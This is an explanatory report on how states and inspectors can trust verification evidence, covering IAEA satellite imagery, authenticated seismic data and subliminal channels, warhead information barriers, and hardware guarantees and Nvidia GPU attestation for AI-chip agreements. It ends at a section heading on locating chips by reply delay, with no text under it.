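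The Agency then buys the image, either by ordering a new one or by finding an existing one in a company's archive. Only archived images can show what a site looked like in the past. Andersson wanted suppliers to take responsibility for delivering the best available set of images of a chosen facility. The Agency has since gained more direct control. The IAEA's *Strengthening the Effectiveness and Improving the Efficiency of Agency Safeguards* (2025) describes online streaming of images and a provider's online catalogue from which staff can pick what they need.

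Purchased images normally come with a licence that limits who may see, copy or publish them. These limits matter to the Agency because it may need to show an image to the inspected state or the Board. Buying images can also reveal what interests the inspectors. A company that receives repeated requests for pictures of one valley can guess that the site is of interest, and its government may be able to find out. Andersson treated the confidentiality of the Agency's image coverage as a security issue separate from the manipulation of images.

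When the image arrives, analysts match it to map coordinates, enhance it and compare it with older pictures. *AI for Nuclear Safeguards Verification* (Parada, Martindale and colleagues, 2024) describes change detection, which compares each pixel or object in one image with its counterpart in another. Software can flag the differences, but a person still has to work out what they mean, such as whether a dark patch is a new pit or the shadow of a crane.

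The Agency then compares the result with the state's declaration. A new building missing from the declared site plan may have an innocent explanation, so the Agency usually asks the state about it or sends inspectors, who can use the image to decide which doors to try and which buildings to measure.

Events in Iran show how far this process goes when inspectors cannot get in. The Agency stopped its fieldwork there for safety reasons when Israel, later joined by the United States, attacked Iranian nuclear facilities in June 2025. According to the IAEA (2025), the Director General's updates during the attacks relied on the Agency's own assessments of commercial images. On 6 February 2026, the Agency told Iran that it had seen regular vehicle traffic near the entrance to a tunnel complex at Isfahan. The IAEA (2026) linked the tunnels to uranium enriched to up to 60% and asked to check on site.

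The pictures gave the Agency a specific reason to ask for access, and Iran could not dismiss them as secret American intelligence, but they could not show what was in the vehicles. PBS's *UN nuclear watchdog says it's unable to verify whether Iran has suspended* quoted the Agency's admission that, without access, it could not confirm "the nature and the purpose of the activities" it had seen at Natanz and Fordow, two other enrichment sites.

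### What the Agency buys, and from whom

The Agency's use of commercial images grew quickly in the late 2010s and then levelled off. Parada and colleagues compiled its annual figures:

| Year | Satellite images acquired |
|---|---|
| 2017 | 556 |
| 2018 | 936 |
| 2019 | 1,951 |
| 2020 | 1,264 |
| 2021 | 1,786 |
| 2022 | 1,795 |
| 2023 | 1,768 |

The count is an imperfect measure of what the Agency can see. One image may cover a single plant or a whole district, and it is unclear how images that staff view through a streaming service are counted. Some images are also gifts. After the March 2011 earthquake that led to the Fukushima nuclear accident, the Agency acquired 157 images of Japan in less than three months, and Quevenco reported that 130 of them were donated.

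The annual summaries omit the cost of the images and the names of the companies that supplied them. The IAEA put the regular safeguards budget for 2022 at €152 million, with another €26 million in extra contributions, but that covers everything from inspectors' travel to seals. Andersson's $1.5 million figure comes from a plan made more than 25 years ago, so it would be a poor guide to current spending.

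The illustrations in the paper by Lafitte and colleagues give some idea of the suppliers. They include images from Maxar in the United States, Airbus in Europe, SI Imaging Services in South Korea, e-GEOS in Italy and ICEYE in Finland. An image credit does not prove that the Agency has a contract with the company, but the sources are much more varied than in 1993, when the Board was looking at one government's photographs.

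The five companies are less politically varied than they look, since all are based in the United States or in countries allied with it. If one refused an order, the Agency could probably go to another. But a state such as North Korea could object that the suppliers all belong to the same camp, and buying from a sixth company in western Europe would not answer that objection. A matching image from a Chinese or Indian satellite would be harder to dismiss.

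### How to tell whether an image is genuine

An image passes through a company's computers before it reaches the Agency, so somebody could alter it on the way. Parada and colleagues, at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in the United States, warned that states might use AI to forge satellite images to incriminate a rival or hide their own activities. Altering images to hide things predates AI, and they cited a Swedish state agency that hid the headquarters of a government organisation on aerial photographs by covering the buildings with pictures of trees and fields.

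The simplest protection against tampering is to buy directly from the satellite's operator, so that fewer people handle the image file. The operator can also sign the file digitally, as sensors in nuclear plants sign their readings, but the signature would still be valid if the operator had edited a building out of the image before signing.

To catch that, the Agency has to examine the content. An image comes with metadata, a record of details such as the satellite, the time and the viewing angle. Analysts can use published orbital data to work out whether the satellite could have seen the site at that moment. They can also check the shadows. On flat ground:

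length of shadow = height of object ÷ tan(angle of the sun above the horizon)

If the metadata give a time when the sun stood 50° above the horizon, a 30-metre chimney should cast a shadow about 25 metres long. If the shadow in the image is 36 metres long, the sun was at about 40°, and the stated time or date is probably wrong. At half-metre resolution, the difference is more than 20 pixels, so it would be easy to see.

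A careful forger would get the shadows right, or would start from a real picture in which they are already right. Somebody could also pass off last year's picture of an empty yard as this year's. Many imaging satellites pass over a place at the same local time each day, so a picture taken on the same date a year earlier would have almost identical shadows.

Comparing images from different owners is a stronger test. If a company deletes a new building from its image, the building will still appear in a competitor's. Adding a radar image makes forgery harder still, because the false scene has to match both how the site looks and how it reflects radio waves. Copies that other customers bought before the dispute began are especially useful, since nobody can recall and alter all of them.

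Some of the comparison images are free. Anyone can download images from the American Landsat 8 and from the European Union's two Sentinel-2 satellites, which together pass over the same place every five days. Sentinel-2's resolution is 10 metres at best, so its images could confirm that a large hall exists or that a field became a building site in May, but not how many uranium cylinders stand in a yard. To confirm that number, the Agency would have to buy a second commercial image taken at about the same time, and there may not be one.

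Parada and colleagues also suggested training AI to spot signs of manipulation. This might be useful as a first filter, but software trained on known forgeries may miss new kinds, and a clean result would not prove that an image is real.

These checks don't help if the company never releases the picture, and governments have restricted image sales, most recently in 2026. They also don't help if the site was disguised before it was photographed, as when North Korea covered a floor of a building with earth.

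### Who tells the Agency where to look

Buying images gives the Agency control over its evidence once it knows where to look, but finding the place is much harder. North Korea covers about 120,000 square kilometres. The sharpest radar mode that Lafitte and colleagues described covers 9 square kilometres per image, so covering the country once would take more than 13,000 images, over seven times as many as the Agency acquired for the whole world in 2023. Sharp optical images cover more ground, but someone would still have to study them all, and a hidden workshop may look like any other factory.

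Intelligence services can narrow the search with informants, intercepted messages and their own satellites. Under the IAEA's Statute, its founding treaty, members should make available information they judge helpful to the Agency. Parada and colleagues noted that some of the Agency's investigations into undeclared nuclear activities had begun with such information.

The IAEA's *Information collection and evaluation* describes material that states and organisations volunteer as "a very small part" of the information the Agency holds, and says that the Agency validates this material and compares it with other evidence. That description may be true but understate the influence of intelligence, because a single set of coordinates can decide which country faces an investigation. The Agency can use commercial images to check such a tip for itself, but they do not correct for the tips that a government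 chose not to pass on, such as those about its allies.

The Agency's experience in Iraq suggests that this dependence can shrink with time. To show that it could still go anywhere, the Agency began inspecting "capable sites", places with enough industrial capacity to support nuclear work. At first it asked countries with strong satellite programmes for images of these sites. Later, according to participants in PNNL's series, its own analysts could pick out candidates from the images they had. But the Agency had unusual powers in Iraq and a large team working on a single country. The same speakers said it had neither the money to collect recent images of every nuclear facility in the world nor the staff to analyse them.

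Buyers of commercial images can also depend on intelligence agencies through the staff who interpret them. Satellite image analysis developed in Cold War intelligence, so national services have long been an obvious place to find experienced analysts. Pabian considered that Cold War experience a sound basis for commercial work. But analysts can keep a former employer's habits without taking orders from it, including its sense of which countries deserve suspicion and what a secret plant ought to look like.

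Those habits can mislead analysts. Pabian described a suspected uranium enrichment plant in Syria that turned out to be a cotton mill, and a round concrete foundation in Iran that looked like the start of a reactor and became a hotel. The Agency can reduce the risk by having analysts from different countries examine the same picture separately. Universities and private groups can also check the work by buying the same image. In 1993, only a few governments could check the photographs of Yongbyon.

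### The alternative: an agency with its own satellites

The international satellite agency that Blix mentioned in 1995 dated back to 1978, when France proposed it at the UN General Assembly's first special session on disarmament. The International Satellite Monitoring Agency would have helped verify arms control agreements and monitor crises. It would have given states without reconnaissance satellites a source of evidence that did not belong to the United States or the Soviet Union.

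The General Assembly asked a group of government experts to study the proposal, and the UN published their report, *The Implications of Establishing an International Satellite Monitoring Agency*, in 1983. The experts judged the agency technically feasible and suggested that it start with a centre for analysing images from national satellites, then add ground stations to receive the data directly, and eventually its own satellites. They estimated that it would cost well under 1% of the world's annual spending on arms. That spending was then roughly $500 billion, so even a tenth of 1% would have been $500 million.

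Opposition from the United States and the Soviet Union was probably a bigger obstacle than cost. They had most of the world's reconnaissance satellites and already used them to check their treaties with each other, so they had little to gain from an agency that would share such evidence with everyone else. Without them, France and its supporters would have had to build and pay for the system largely on their own.

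The IAEA's imagery unit does much of what the experts had planned for the first stage, though only for nuclear safeguards. Market growth has weakened the case for going further, because the Agency can now use hundreds of satellites without building one. But some of the case remains, because an agency that controlled its own satellites would not need a company's permission to take a picture, and no supplier would see which places interested it. Such satellites are also much cheaper than they were in 1983. Lafitte and colleagues attributed a rapid expansion in what is available from orbit to smaller satellites and affordable launches.

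Owning satellites, however, would bring back the older problem of trusting the supplier. Unless the agency built the satellites itself, it would have to order them from companies in a handful of countries, and inspected states would want to know what else the makers had put inside. The member states would also have to agree on where to point the cameras. In a dispute like the one over Yongbyon, a state that feared what the images would show would have strong reason to object.

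## Design the equipment jointly so that neither side has to trust the other

Seals cannot remove a flaw that the maker built into an instrument. If one side designs a device alone, the other receives a finished product with many unexplained design choices. Supporters of joint design therefore think authentication after delivery comes too late. They want both sides to review the plans, question every part and agree on what the device may do before anyone builds it.

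### Seismic stations for a test ban

By 1988, Sandia had been working on this problem for nearly two decades. Verifying a ban on all nuclear tests would require seismometers inside the inspected countries to detect underground explosions. Gustavus Simmons, a mathematician at Sandia, assumed that both the host, the country with the station, and the monitor, the party receiving its data, would cheat if they could. The host might replace the record of an explosion with one from a quiet day, and the monitor might use the station to send home information unrelated to earthquakes or explosions.

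The obvious protection against the host is to encrypt the data with a secret key. Simmons (1985), in *The Subliminal Channel and Digital Signatures*, described a station that adds an agreed pattern to each reading and encrypts the two together. The monitor decrypts the message and looks for the pattern. In his example, the reading is a 48-bit number followed by 16 zeros. There are 2⁶⁴ possible encrypted messages, but only 2⁴⁸ of them decrypt to something that ends in 16 zeros. A host who doesn't know the key can only guess:

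chance of a successful forgery = 2⁴⁸ ÷ 2⁶⁴ = 1 in 65,536

However, because the link is encrypted, the host cannot see what else the station is sending. If the monitor hands over the key in advance, the host can read every message but can also forge messages, because the same key encrypts and decrypts. If the monitor instead hands over each key after the message has been sent, the host can discover spying only after the secret has left the country. A shared key also cannot prove to anyone else that a message is authentic, since either side could have written it.

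With public-key cryptography, the station encrypts each message with a secret key, and the host holds a second key that can only decrypt. The host can therefore read each message before forwarding it but cannot forge one. Digital signatures work on the same principle.

The monitor still knows the station's secret key, so it could invent an explosion and accuse the host, and a third country could not tell who was lying. *How to insure that data acquired to verify treaty compliance are trustworthy* (Simmons, 1988) solves this by linking two or more authentication channels, so that each party contributes one and has to trust only its own. A forger would then need the cooperation of every party. No party can discredit the evidence alone either, for example by publishing its key and claiming that anyone could have forged the record.

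Simmons assumed that a working measurement system already existed and that the parties could cheat only by manipulating its data. Under those assumptions, he concluded that "a complete technical solution" was available, but it does not cover a seismometer designed not to record certain tremors.

### A message hidden in the signature

Simmons also found that the monitor could cheat through the authentication. Suppose the station secretly has two encryption keys, and the host's key decrypts the output of either one to the same expected reading. The monitor checks which key the station used, and counts the first as a 0 and the second as a 1. Every reading then carries one extra bit that the host cannot see. Simmons called this a subliminal channel.

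Newer signature schemes had room for much longer messages. In one that the cryptographer Taher ElGamal had proposed, the signer chooses a new random number, r, for each message. The scheme also uses a public prime number p, a public base w and the signer's secret number u. To sign a message m, the signer calculates two numbers, x and y:

x = wʳ (mod p)

m = ux + ry (mod p − 1), solved for y

Here "mod" means that only the remainder after division counts. Anyone can check x and y against the signer's public key without knowing u or r. But the signer can use a secret message as r instead of a random number, and a receiver who knows u can work backwards to find the message.

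As a toy example, let p = 23, w = 5 and u = 3, and suppose the station wants to sign the reading 10 while secretly sending the number 7. It calculates x = 5⁷ (mod 23) = 17, then finds that y = 13 fits the second equation, because 3 × 17 + 7 × 13 = 142, which leaves a remainder of 10 when divided by 22. The host checks the pair (17, 13) and finds a valid signature for the reading 10. The monitor knows u, so it can work out that r was 7. Real systems use very large numbers, so the hidden message can be as long as the open one.

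The receiver has to know the signer's secret number, so it could also forge signatures. This would be a serious drawback between strangers, but a monitor that supplied the station probably has the number anyway. In an abstract copied to the Cypherpunks mailing list (1993), Simmons reported that the US government's Digital Signature Algorithm allowed a channel similar to the one in ElGamal's scheme.

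Even a few hidden bits could matter. Simmons recalled a plan for the US-Soviet SALT II missile treaty in which the United States would prove how many missiles it had placed in a field of 1,000 silos without revealing which silos held them. Ten hidden bits could identify any one silo, since 2¹⁰ is 1,024. Simmons gave this account 20 years after the discovery. ScienceBlogs (2018) reported that a reader who seemed to know about Cold War missiles doubted the treaty background, and that the US National Security Agency (NSA) thought the method worked in theory but would be easy to prevent in practice.

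The host can prevent it by adding its own randomness. Desmedt (1988) proposed in *Subliminalfree Authentication and Signature* that the station send its supposedly random number to the host first. The host multiplies it by another random number and passes on the result. When the station later answers the monitor's test questions, the host adjusts the answers to match. The monitor can still confirm that the message came from the station, but the host's number has scrambled anything hidden in it. The host never learns the station's secret, so it still cannot forge a message.

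This protection takes time, because the station and the monitor have to exchange several rounds of questions and answers for each message. Desmedt had a version for signatures but considered it less practical. Neither version stops a station from signalling through tiny delays in its transmissions, which needs a separate remedy. The host has to insist on these measures while the parties are still designing the station, since it cannot add its own random number to a system that has no step for it.

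### Stations that sign their own data

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 has not entered into force, but the organisation preparing for it already runs a worldwide network of monitoring stations. Under the *Protocol to the Comprehensive Nuclear Test-Ban Treaty*, states host the stations or take responsibility for them, and the organisation's technical staff help them meet the agreed requirements. A station's operators may therefore work for the government it is meant to monitor.

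A Sandia paper, *Authentication of data for monitoring a comprehensive test ban treaty*, recommended public-key authentication at every critical station. Public keys suit a treaty with many members because each member can check a signature without being able to forge one. *Data Authentication Demonstration for Radionuclide Stations* describes a 1999 test on an automatic station that monitors radioactive material. The station signed its data, and a data centre verified the signatures. The centre also authenticated its own commands, and could order the station to replace its key pair and send back the new public key. If a station creates its own keys, nobody else needs to hold the private key.

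The organisation's network follows this pattern, with stations signing their data and the data centre in Vienna checking the signatures. The Sandia papers cover a recommendation and a trial, so they do not show how consistently the stations sign their data today.

A host may also need to remove secret information from the data before the monitor sees it, particularly when the monitoring takes place near nuclear weapons. *Novel Authentication of Monitoring Data* describes the "Red Box", a device that checks that data came from genuine monitoring equipment and then signs it. The host reviews the signed data, blacks out anything secret and forwards the rest, which the monitor can still authenticate.

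All these schemes depend on the equipment that does the signing. Don Coppersmith, a cryptographer who reviewed a book on the subject, listed the questions the two sides would ask about each other. According to WordDisk's *Gustavus Simmons*, one of them was "Who supplies the hardware?"

### Measuring a warhead without revealing its design

The question is hardest when the object is a nuclear warhead. Before a state dismantles one under a treaty, inspectors want to confirm that it is real. Its gamma rays and neutrons can show this, but they also reveal how much plutonium or uranium it contains and how the parts fit together. Designers have therefore proposed an information barrier, a system that measures the object but shows only whether it passed.

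An inspector who sees only a green light has to trust whoever built it. Alexander Glaser of Princeton University warned in the university's *Vintage Apple computer system* (2019) that a host who owns the weapon, builds the machine and controls the room can make the light turn green whenever it likes. In an account reposted by the Lifeboat Foundation, he said that Russian inspectors saw such a light on a visit to the United States in the early 2000s, and that one of them remarked that the test proved only that the Americans had a green LED connected to a battery.

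Much of the work from that period was part of the Trilateral Initiative, in which Russia, the United States and the IAEA studied from 1996 to 2002 how the Agency could verify material from dismantled weapons. *Vintage electronics for trusted radiation measurements and verified dismantlement of nuclear weapons* (Kütt and Glaser, 2019) reviewed the equipment. American researchers developed the system, which checked six properties, or attributes, of the object, using four computers to collect data from the detectors and a fifth to combine the results. Its American successor needed only one main computer, but it ran Windows XP. Kütt and Glaser concluded that designers had praised simplicity for years but mostly failed to achieve it, which left the other side with more hardware and software than it could examine.

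In the UK-Norway Initiative, launched in 2007, a state with nuclear weapons and a state without them tried for the first time to develop an information barrier together. The partners first made a device that detected cobalt-60, a stand-in for the material in a real weapon. A second prototype measured the ratio of two plutonium isotopes. They built its modules from commercially available parts, used a simple 8-bit processor, and published the software and circuit plans. The project showed that the two kinds of state could produce such a device together, but an inspector would still have to establish that the device in use matched the published plans.

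Random selection can help. Suppose the host supplies ten identical copies of a device, and the inspectors pick one at random for the measurement and take another five apart. If the host has put a hidden switch in one copy, the inspectors have a 10% chance of using that copy and a 50% chance of finding the switch in one of the five. Rigging more copies reduces the host's chance of cheating undetected. With three rigged copies, the chance that the inspectors use one and find none of the others falls to 5%, and the chance that they find at least one rises to about 92%. Kütt and Glaser did not record whether the inspectors chose copies at random in the Trilateral or UK-Norway work.

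The inspectors have to choose their sample before the measurement, because afterwards the device may contain secrets and the host will be reluctant to let it leave. According to Kütt and Glaser, no system in thirty years had both convinced a host that it could safely measure a classified object and given inspectors high confidence in the result, which might require access to the equipment afterwards. Sampling also assumes that the inspectors will recognise a hidden switch, which could be anywhere among a modern processor's billions of transistors.

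### A processor from the 1970s

Kütt and Glaser built their detector around an Apple IIe home computer because its 6502 processor is simple enough to understand completely. The processor was designed in the 1970s and has only 4,237 transistors. Enthusiasts have photographed the chip, reconstructed its whole circuit and built a working copy from separate transistors. The current manufacturer estimates that total production may have reached ten billion, so either side could obtain the chips without asking the other.

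The 6502's age is also an advantage, because nobody in the 1970s could have planned a flaw to defeat a warhead detector that did not exist yet. This argument applies only to chips made at that time, since the 6502 is still in production.

Kütt and Glaser compared each object with a template, a stored measurement of an object known to be genuine. In practice, inspectors might make the template by measuring a randomly selected warhead after watching the host take it off its missile. Template systems can use simpler detectors and take minutes instead of hours. Their main disadvantage is that the template is secret, and someone has to store it safely.

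The device counts 262,144 gamma rays, sorts them by energy into 12 groups and compares each group with the template:

χ² = the sum, over all 12 groups, of (measured count − template count)² ÷ template count

If the template has 20,000 counts in a group and the new measurement has 20,400, that group adds 400² ÷ 20,000, or 8, to the total. Random variation in all 12 groups would normally produce a total of about 11. Kütt and Glaser set the limit for a match at 100, but said states would have to negotiate the figure, because genuine warheads of the same type vary in age and manufacture.

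They tested the device on a genuine object, which was cobalt-60, and a fake, which was the same cobalt with a weak caesium-137 source added. The test clearly separated the two across 150 measurements of each. Each measurement took two to three minutes at the radiation levels expected in an inspection. The program needed about 4,000 bytes, short enough for both sides to read line by line.

This was a laboratory prototype. Its designers built it without the participation of rival governments and had not tried it on a real warhead. The added circuit boards contained newer parts, including a ready-made high-voltage module, although Kütt and Glaser thought simpler components could replace it. A host could also put a modern chip inside an old casing, so inspectors would still have to confirm that the processor was a real 6502, perhaps by comparing X-ray images with the known circuit.

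### An extra processor for AI chips

A 6502 processor can sort gamma rays, but it could not keep up with the data moving through an AI chip. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes a much more powerful device, called a flexHEG, for agreements on AI. The British research agency ARIA commissioned the project.

Each AI chip would share a tamper-proof enclosure with a second chip, the guarantee processor. All data and instructions entering or leaving the AI chip would pass through the guarantee processor, which could read them and would sign statements about how the owner had used the AI chip. Guarantee processors on many chips could combine their records to show, for example, that a company had trained a model with less than an agreed amount of computation, without giving the exact amount. If anyone tried to open the enclosure, a separate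 circuit would erase the signing keys and could also disable the AI chip permanently.

Such a device could replace a human inspector trusted by both sides, but only if neither side suspected that it secretly served the other's interests. Petrie and colleagues therefore wanted the design to be fully open source, so that any state could search it for hidden functions. They also wanted an enclosure that could withstand attacks by a government, and supply-chain monitoring that satisfied every party. They were confident that some version was feasible, but expected early versions to compromise on security.

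In a companion report, *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, Aarne and Petrie (2025) considered how rival states could come to trust the design. They thought an international body would eventually have to set a standard and oversee production. The quickest option would be to adapt security features that chip companies already sell. But these companies design for commercial risks and work under pressure to release new chips. Their security features are often so closely tied to the rest of the product that other manufacturers could not copy them.

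Open designs such as OpenTitan and Caliptra avoid some of these problems. Both provide a root of trust, which is the key and circuitry that all of a chip's later security checks depend on. OpenTitan, which Google started with several partners, can be a separate chip. Caliptra, from AMD, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, is a block of circuitry that a manufacturer builds into a larger processor. The two sides could buy, sample and take apart a separate chip more easily, but it would have less access to what the AI processor was doing. Caliptra would have more access from inside the processor, but the manufacturer's own closed circuitry would surround it. Neither was designed to verify treaties, and Aarne and Petrie noted that open projects of this kind usually have few resources, though governments could provide more.

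Publishing a design does not guarantee that anyone will find a weakness in it. Aarne and Petrie pointed to suspicions that the NSA had deliberately weakened two American encryption standards, DES and Dual_EC_DRBG, even though outsiders could study both. A detailed international review could require the designers to justify each choice. If they could not explain why they had preferred one option, the other side could ask for a different one. A sufficiently suspicious state might insist on starting again with a joint design.

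Aarne and Petrie thought the enclosure most needed a new design. Specialists can check software and circuit logic with mathematical proofs, but the science of physical protection is less developed. The states might therefore adapt an existing open processor and design only the enclosure together.

### From an open design to the finished chip

The main objection to open designs is that a factory can publish one circuit and manufacture another. Aarne and Petrie accepted this objection and made oversight of production a condition of trust. They suggested locking the factory's machines to the approved design unless a representative of the international body agreed to a change. Cameras and staff from each major bloc would watch the work. Someone other than the manufacturer would test every guarantee processor, and a random draw would decide which testing centre received it. Customers would also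 receive random selections of finished devices, so nobody could arrange to buy a rigged batch.

The international body would examine a small random sample more thoroughly, testing the devices' behaviour, trying to break in and comparing detailed images of some chips with the design. If it samples a fraction p of all devices, and someone has rigged n of them, then:

chance of sampling at least one rigged device = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

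If examiners sample one device in every thousand, as Aarne and Petrie suggested, the chance of catching at least one rigged device is 63% when 1,000 are rigged and more than 99% when 5,000 are. This would strongly deter a state that wanted to train a large model in secret, which takes many chips. But Aarne and Petrie noted that stealing a powerful model might require only one compromised device, and the chance of sampling that device would be 0.1%. The figures also assume that examiners would notice that a sampled device was rigged, which is far from certain with a modern chip.

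States that don't trust each other's factories could instead use two guarantee processors, one from each bloc, and pass all data through both. The device would lock if their outputs differed. A hidden function in one processor would be of little use unless the other had it too. A third country could trust the pair as long as it believed the blocs were not working together. This resembles Simmons's 1988 arrangement, in which each party had to trust only its own contribution.

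Signatures would complicate the comparison. If each processor chose its own random numbers, as in ElGamal's scheme, two honest processors would produce different signatures for the same statement. The blocs would have to agree on a way to generate the numbers together, which could also make it harder to hide messages in them.

Aarne and Petrie estimated that adding a second set of security hardware might raise the cost of that hardware from, say, 5% to 10% of the price of the AI chip. Both sides would still have to trust the enclosure around the mechanism that compares the outputs. Aarne and Petrie suggested placing one bloc's enclosure inside the other's, or having each bloc make the enclosures for its rival's chips, since each would want its rival's enclosures to be hard to open. They rejected having each bloc make its rival's guarantee processors, because a bloc that supplied all of them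 might be able to use a hidden flaw to restrict its rival's chips.

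## Rely on the security built in by the chip's manufacturer

A jointly designed guarantee processor would take years to develop and build. Nvidia, the American company that dominates the market for AI chips, already sells processors that can sign statements about their identity and software. It developed this feature for commercial customers, such as a hospital that wants to process patient records on a cloud company's computers without letting that company read them. Some researchers want to use the same feature to check compliance with agreements on AI, and some American politicians want to use it to locate exported chips.

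### The case for using what already exists

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) considers how the United States and China could each check that the other was keeping an agreement between them. Inspectors could visit data centres, count the chips and install cameras. This could start immediately, but the inspected state would have to let foreigners into some of its most sensitive buildings. Chips that attest to their location remotely would avoid that, and might reveal only their general area.

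Remote checks can also cover very many chips. Nvidia advertises an online service that can check anything from one workstation to data centres with thousands of GPUs, the graphics processing units that train and run most AI models. Intel (2026) offers a service that checks its own processors together with Nvidia's and accepts up to eight GPUs per request. A verification body could therefore check 100,000 GPUs with 12,500 automated requests. *The Chip Security Act*, by the American campaign group CAIS Action Fund, defends a bill that would require location checks on exported chips. It argues that these checks could use Nvidia's existing attestation channels and would need only a software update.

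Attestation can also help protect secrets. Nvidia's "confidential computing" creates a trusted execution environment, a protected area that even the computer's administrators cannot read or alter. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes how Blackwell chips protect a model's weights (the numbers it has learned), the user's prompts and the model's output, both in memory and on the links between processors. Scher and Thiergart suggested that two states could use such an environment to run only code that both had approved. One state could then run a safety test on the other's model and learn the result without seeing the weights.

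If the chip's built-in security worked, it would ease both the inspectors' fear of false data and the host's fear of spying. Scher and Thiergart expected basic versions to be available soon, but doubted that existing chips could withstand an attack by a well-resourced state.

### One attestation from start to finish

Nvidia has published only part of how its system works. Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2025) reconstructed much of the rest in *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*. They intercepted messages between an H100 (from the earlier Hopper generation) and its software, and compared what they found with Nvidia's patents.

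In the factory, each GPU receives a unique and permanent secret, the device identity key. Nvidia issues a certificate for it, a signed statement that the key belongs to a genuine Nvidia GPU. When the GPU starts, it first runs code that nobody can change. This code checks Nvidia's signature on the firmware, the software that controls the chip, before letting it run. The GPU then combines its device identity key with measurements of the firmware to create a second key, the attestation key.

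The verifier can then check the GPU as follows:

1. **The verifier sends a fresh random number.** The GPU has to include it in its reply. NVIDIA's *GPU Claims*, the company's list of checks, includes whether the two numbers match. Without this step, an owner could record a good reply, change the firmware and play back the recording.
2. **The GPU returns a signed report.** The report has 64 records, each with a hash of some component. A hash is a short code calculated from a file, and it changes if anyone alters the file. According to Nvidia, the measurements cover the firmware, the hardware configuration and the GPU's state at start-up and while running. The GPU signs the report with its attestation key.
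3. **The verifier traces the signature to Nvidia.** The device identity key vouches for the attestation key, and further certificates link the device to Nvidia's root certificate, which the company signs itself. There are five certificates in all. The verifier uses its own stored copy of the root, because someone who controlled the computer could supply a false one.
4. **The verifier checks for revocation.** It asks Nvidia whether each certificate is still valid. NVIDIA's *API Documentation* lists three possible answers: good, revoked and unknown. Revocation lets Nvidia withdraw its backing from a chip whose key has leaked, for example.
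5. **The verifier compares the measurements with reference values.** Nvidia publishes the hashes it expects for each version of its firmware. If any measurement differs, the GPU fails.

The GPU also reports whether its debugging functions are on. This matters because engineers' tools can sometimes bypass a chip's normal protections.

### What a pass leaves out

A GPU that passes Nvidia's attestation is genuine and runs firmware that Nvidia has approved, but the verifier does not know what the GPU is computing. In *What do "Driver" measurements from NVIDIA RIM Service actually measure?*, a discussion on Nvidia's developer forum, a user altered the driver, the software through which a computer controls its GPU, and the GPU still passed. A reply explained that the GPU signs measurements of its own firmware and settings, and that the attestation does not check the driver directly.

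The driver and the AI program start on the computer's main processor, the CPU, so the verifier needs a second attestation from the CPU, which measures the software the operator has loaded. For this reason, Intel describes a GPU on its own as an incomplete trusted environment. The verification body therefore has to trust two manufacturers, and the usual suppliers of suitable CPUs, Intel and AMD, are American too.

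The CPU's measurement is also just a hash, so somebody has to know which program it stands for. *Attestation in the age of AI* (2026), from the Trusted Computing Group, an industry body that sets standards for this technology, argues that a hash is meaningful only when tied to something like an audit. It adds that an unexplained hash is no protection if a government forces a cloud company to install a compromised program. In an AI agreement, both states would have to review a program, such as one that adds up the computation used in training, and agree on its hash. The verifier would then accept reports only from computers running that program.

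Chips that send no report are a bigger gap. Suppose a data centre has 10,000 GPUs, or 240,000 GPU-hours a day, and approved programs account for 228,000 of those hours. The other 12,000 add up to 1.2 million unexplained GPU-hours over 100 days, which might be enough for a prohibited training run. Scher and Thiergart wanted data centres to show that too few unverified hours remained for a violation. This calculation needs a reliable count of the chips, which attestation cannot provide because a hidden GPU sends no report.

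Failed checks also need careful handling. If one GPU in a thousand failed the check for an innocent reason, checking 100,000 would produce 100 false alarms. The Trusted Computing Group warns that a single wrong result can condemn equipment worth millions. Between rival states, a false alarm could also look like evidence of cheating.

### Who controls each part

Nvidia describes attestation as "independent confirmation" that a system is authentic and unmodified. This is a reasonable description for a cloud customer, who wants a check on the cloud company from someone else. A verification body would also need to be independent of Nvidia and of the American government, and Nvidia controls every major element of the process:

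| Element | Who controls it today | What the verification body would take on Nvidia's word | What it could do itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| Device key | Nvidia provides it during manufacture | Nobody has kept a copy, and nobody can extract it from the chip | Record the identity certificate of every chip its inspectors have seen |
| Root certificate | Nvidia signs it | Nvidia certifies only genuine chips and keeps its signing key safe | Store its own copy and reject any chip missing from its own register |
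| Firmware signing | Nvidia signs all approved firmware | The firmware has no hidden functions and reports its measurements honestly | Reject versions it has not approved, though it cannot sign a replacement |
| Reference values | Nvidia generates, signs and publishes them | The values belong to firmware that works as Nvidia describes | Keep an archive and make the comparison on its own computers |
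| Revocation service | Nvidia decides which certificates to revoke | Each answer reflects the security of the chip and nothing else | Store recent answers and keep its own list of suspect chips |

Comparing measurements would be the easiest part to take over. Nvidia's *Attestation using Local Verifier* describes software that does this on the user's side. The software still gets the reference values and revocation status from Nvidia, as does Intel's local option. Without a local verifier, Intel's service relies on Nvidia's service to check the GPU and returns an error if Nvidia's is unavailable.

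Reference values are fairly easy to collect. IETF's *NVIDIA endorsement distribution API* gives a web address where anyone can list and download the available files. A verification body could archive them and notice if Nvidia later replaced one. But the certificates that support the values expire. In a sample result that Intel published, the certificate for the driver values expires in December 2027, while the GPU's own certificate lasts until the year 9999. The body would eventually have to obtain new files or decide to trust the old ones after their certificates expired.

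Revocation data go out of date much faster. In Nvidia's sample response, the next update is due after one day. Nvidia's *Customer-Managed Attestation* describes software that stores revocation data and reference values on the customer's premises, including for systems without internet access, but it is available only by agreement with the company. A verification body that used it would still rely on Nvidia's decisions. It could miss a warning about a leaked key if it stopped taking updates, but accepting every update would let Nvidia make any chip fail the check.

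The firmware would be the hardest part to replace. Gu and colleagues found most of the relevant code closed, and could not be certain which of two security processors inside the GPU performed the attestation. They also scanned the H100's control registers, the internal settings through which software manages the chip. With confidential computing on, almost all returned zero, but 1,042 did not. Gu and colleagues did not know what most of these were for and urged Nvidia to explain. Nvidia's software licence prohibits customers from reverse engineering code that the company supplies only in compiled form. A verification body would need a different contract to examine the firmware properly.

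The body could reduce its dependence on Nvidia by issuing its own certificates. Inspectors could record each chip's identity when it arrived at a data centre, and the body could then sign a statement that the chip existed. Nvidia could no longer add nonexistent chips to the register, or remove real ones by revoking their certificates. But if someone had copied the device keys during manufacture, the body would be certifying keys that another party could use.

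### Locating a chip by the delay in its reply

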